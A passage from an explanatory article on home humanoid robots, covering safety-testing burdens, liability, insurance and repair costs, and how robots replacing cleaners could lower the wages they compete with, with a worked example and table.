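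But if a million homes each used a robot for two hours a day, one injury in 100,000 hours would still mean 20 injuries a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million hours would take the same hundred robots 34 years. Each update to the model could also change the robot's behaviour, and then the earlier hours of testing might not count.

Makers can avoid much of this testing by adding a simple safety controller that stops the arm when it moves too fast or presses too hard, regardless of the AI model's output. Engineers can test this controller separately. But it may slow the robot down, and it wouldn't detect that the robot had left a tea towel on a hot stove.

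### Who pays when something goes wrong?

If a home robot injures a visitor, the cause could be a faulty arm, a bad decision by the AI model, a remote operator's mistake or the owner's carelessness. Different companies may have supplied the arm and the model. Macquarie lists the division of responsibility as one of the obstacles to humanoids, which it considers more complex than self-driving cars. A company that makes the whole robot can accept the risk itself, but a small maker that uses another firm's model needs to agree with that firm on who pays.

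Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims, and home robots have hardly any. Early premiums could therefore be high, which would lower what buyers would pay for the robot. For the household with an hour of chores a day, each extra $100 a year for insurance or repairs reduces the price worth paying by about $380. A $500 annual premium would cut that price from about $10,700 to $8,800.

Home robots would also need repair technicians. Suppose each robot needs two visits a year, and a technician makes four visits a day, 230 days a year. A million robots would then need about 2,200 technicians, which is manageable. The first few thousand owners would be harder to serve because they would live far apart, so technicians would spend much of their time driving.

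### Robots could lower the wages they compete with

Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley suggests judging the size of the humanoid market by the labour that robots could replace. But if robots take over much of one kind of work, the people who still do it may have to accept lower pay, and the next robot will then save its buyer less.

Suppose a city pays for a million hours of cleaning a year at $20 an hour, and the wage falls by $1 for every 10% of the work that robots take. Buyers stop adding robots when the wage falls to what a robot costs for the same amount of work.

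| Robot's cost per hour of human work | Share of work robots take | Yearly spending on robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $18 | 20% | $3.6 million |
| $15 | 50% | $7.5 million |
| $12 | 80% | $9.6 million |

Multiplying all the hours by today's wage would give a forecast of $20 million, more than twice the spending in any of these cases. If wages didn't fall, even the $18 robot would do all the work.

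The real effect could be much weaker. If cleaners can easily move to other jobs, employers have to keep paying them nearly as much as before. In ageing countries, a shortage of workers could also keep wages high, as Bank of America expects. If the minimum wage were $16, the $15 robot would take all the work, and cleaners would lose their jobs instead of part of their pay. People would also buy more cleaning if it were cheaper, which would leave more work for both robots and cleaners.

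If AI displaced many office workers, some would look for manual jobs, and wages for those jobs could fall before robots had taken much of the work. Families might then hire a cleaner instead of buying a robot.
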